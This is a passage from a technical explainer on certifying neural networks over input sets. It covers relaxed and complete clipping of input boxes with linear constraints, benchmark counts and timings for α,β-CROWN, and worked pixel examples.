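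Relaxed clipping uses an inequality to shrink the box. For each pixel, it sets all other pixels to the values that make the inequality easiest to satisfy, then calculates the range of values the pixel can take. If two pixels, x1 and x2, both lie in [0.2, 0.8] and x1 + x2 is at most 0.7, then x1 can be at most 0.5, because x2 is at least 0.2. The same limit applies to x2. For one inequality, this gives the smallest box containing every point of the original box that satisfies it, in time proportional to the number of pixels.

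"Complete clipping" keeps the box but uses the inequality when it bounds a neuron. To find the minimum of a·x over a box with centre m and radii r_i, subject to g·x + h ≤ 0, it maximises

(a + βg)·m − Σ_i |a_i + βg_i| r_i + βh

over all β ≥ 0. Every such β gives a sound lower bound, because βg·x + βh is never positive where the inequality holds. The expression is piecewise linear in β, so the certifier only has to sort the points where its slope changes and find the best one. For several inequalities, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

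Zhou and colleagues counted how many subproblems the certifier had to examine on three competition benchmarks:

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed | Complete | Time, relaxed | Time, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of controllers (lsnc) | 142.3 million | 92.4 million | 5.3 million | 99 s | 84 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 7.2 million | 3.1 million | 1.5 million | 151 s | 169 s |
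| Networks in computer systems (NN4Sys) | 4.4 million | 2.7 million | 2.1 million | 1,194 s | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always needed the fewest subproblems, but it took longer than relaxed clipping on two of the three benchmarks because each subproblem requires more work. On a hard stability problem for a quadrotor drone, α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish in three days. It took about 58 hours with relaxed clipping and about 22 hours with complete clipping.

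The gains were smaller for image classifiers, where the certifier splits on neurons. Adding clipping to BICCOS, an existing branching method, raised the number of verified properties from 121 to 131 on CIFAR-100 and from 138 to 144 on TinyImageNet. A general linear-programming solver could also find such bounds with similar accuracy, but it took 2.47 seconds per round even when limited to ten iterations, compared with 0.0028 seconds for complete clipping.

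Zhou and colleagues write that the constraints can also come from other sources. An equation such as x1 + x2 = 1 would become two inequalities. Relaxed clipping alone could not use them to shrink the box around the two-pixel segment, because [0.2, 0.8] for both pixels is already the smallest box that contains it.

That changes once the certifier splits the box. If it restricts x1 to [0.2, 0.3], the equation restricts x2 to [0.7, 0.8], and s is at least 0.9. Dividing the range of x1 into six equal parts in this way produces the same six boxes as splitting the segment. So a certifier can prove A by splitting the box if it knows the equation, but not otherwise.

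Complete clipping needs no splitting here. For the lower bound of s, it uses x1 + x2 ≥ 1, and the expression to maximise becomes

1 − 0.6 |1 − β|.

At β = 0 this equals 0.4, the box's bound. At β = 1 it equals 1, the exact minimum on the segment, so A holds.

With more pixels, the equations have to link each pixel to another one, and adjusting one multiplier at a time may stop before reaching the best bound. Suppose three pixels change by the same amount, between −0.1 and 0.1, so the changes x1, x2 and x3 satisfy x2 = x1 and x3 = x1. The function x1 + x2 − 2x3 is always 0 when the changes are equal, but it can be as low as −0.4 on the box. If the certifier uses x2 = x1 to replace x2, it gets 2x1 − 2x3, and x3 = x1 then gives the exact value, 0. If it replaces x1 instead, it gets 2x2 − 2x3. Neither equation can improve this on its own, because neither links x2 to x3 directly, so the bound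 stays at −0.4. Both results are sound, but using a single input t for all three changes avoids the problem.

### When a single box is enough

A single box works well for short segments. On the segment from (0.45, 0.55) to (0.55, 0.45), each pixel changes by only 0.1, and the box gives s ≥ 0.9, which is enough to prove property A. The box also loses little precision if the brightening and darkening pixels rarely cancel in the network's first layer.

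Certification can succeed on larger boxes if the network was trained with interval bounds. An earlier proof for a box may also already cover the segment. If a certifier has proved that the label stays the same when each pixel of an image changes independently by up to 2/255, the proof covers every segment centred on that image along which each pixel changes by at most 4/255 from end to end. This proof is stronger than one for the segment alone because it also covers noisy versions of the images.

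Some tools accept only boxes, and sometimes the user cannot change the network file. The user can then try one box around the whole segment first, which takes a single run. If that fails, the user can halve the segment and try again. With exact arithmetic, repeated halving eventually proves every property that holds on the segment with some margin. This is true even with interval bound propagation, because the bounds approach the network's true outputs as the boxes shrink.
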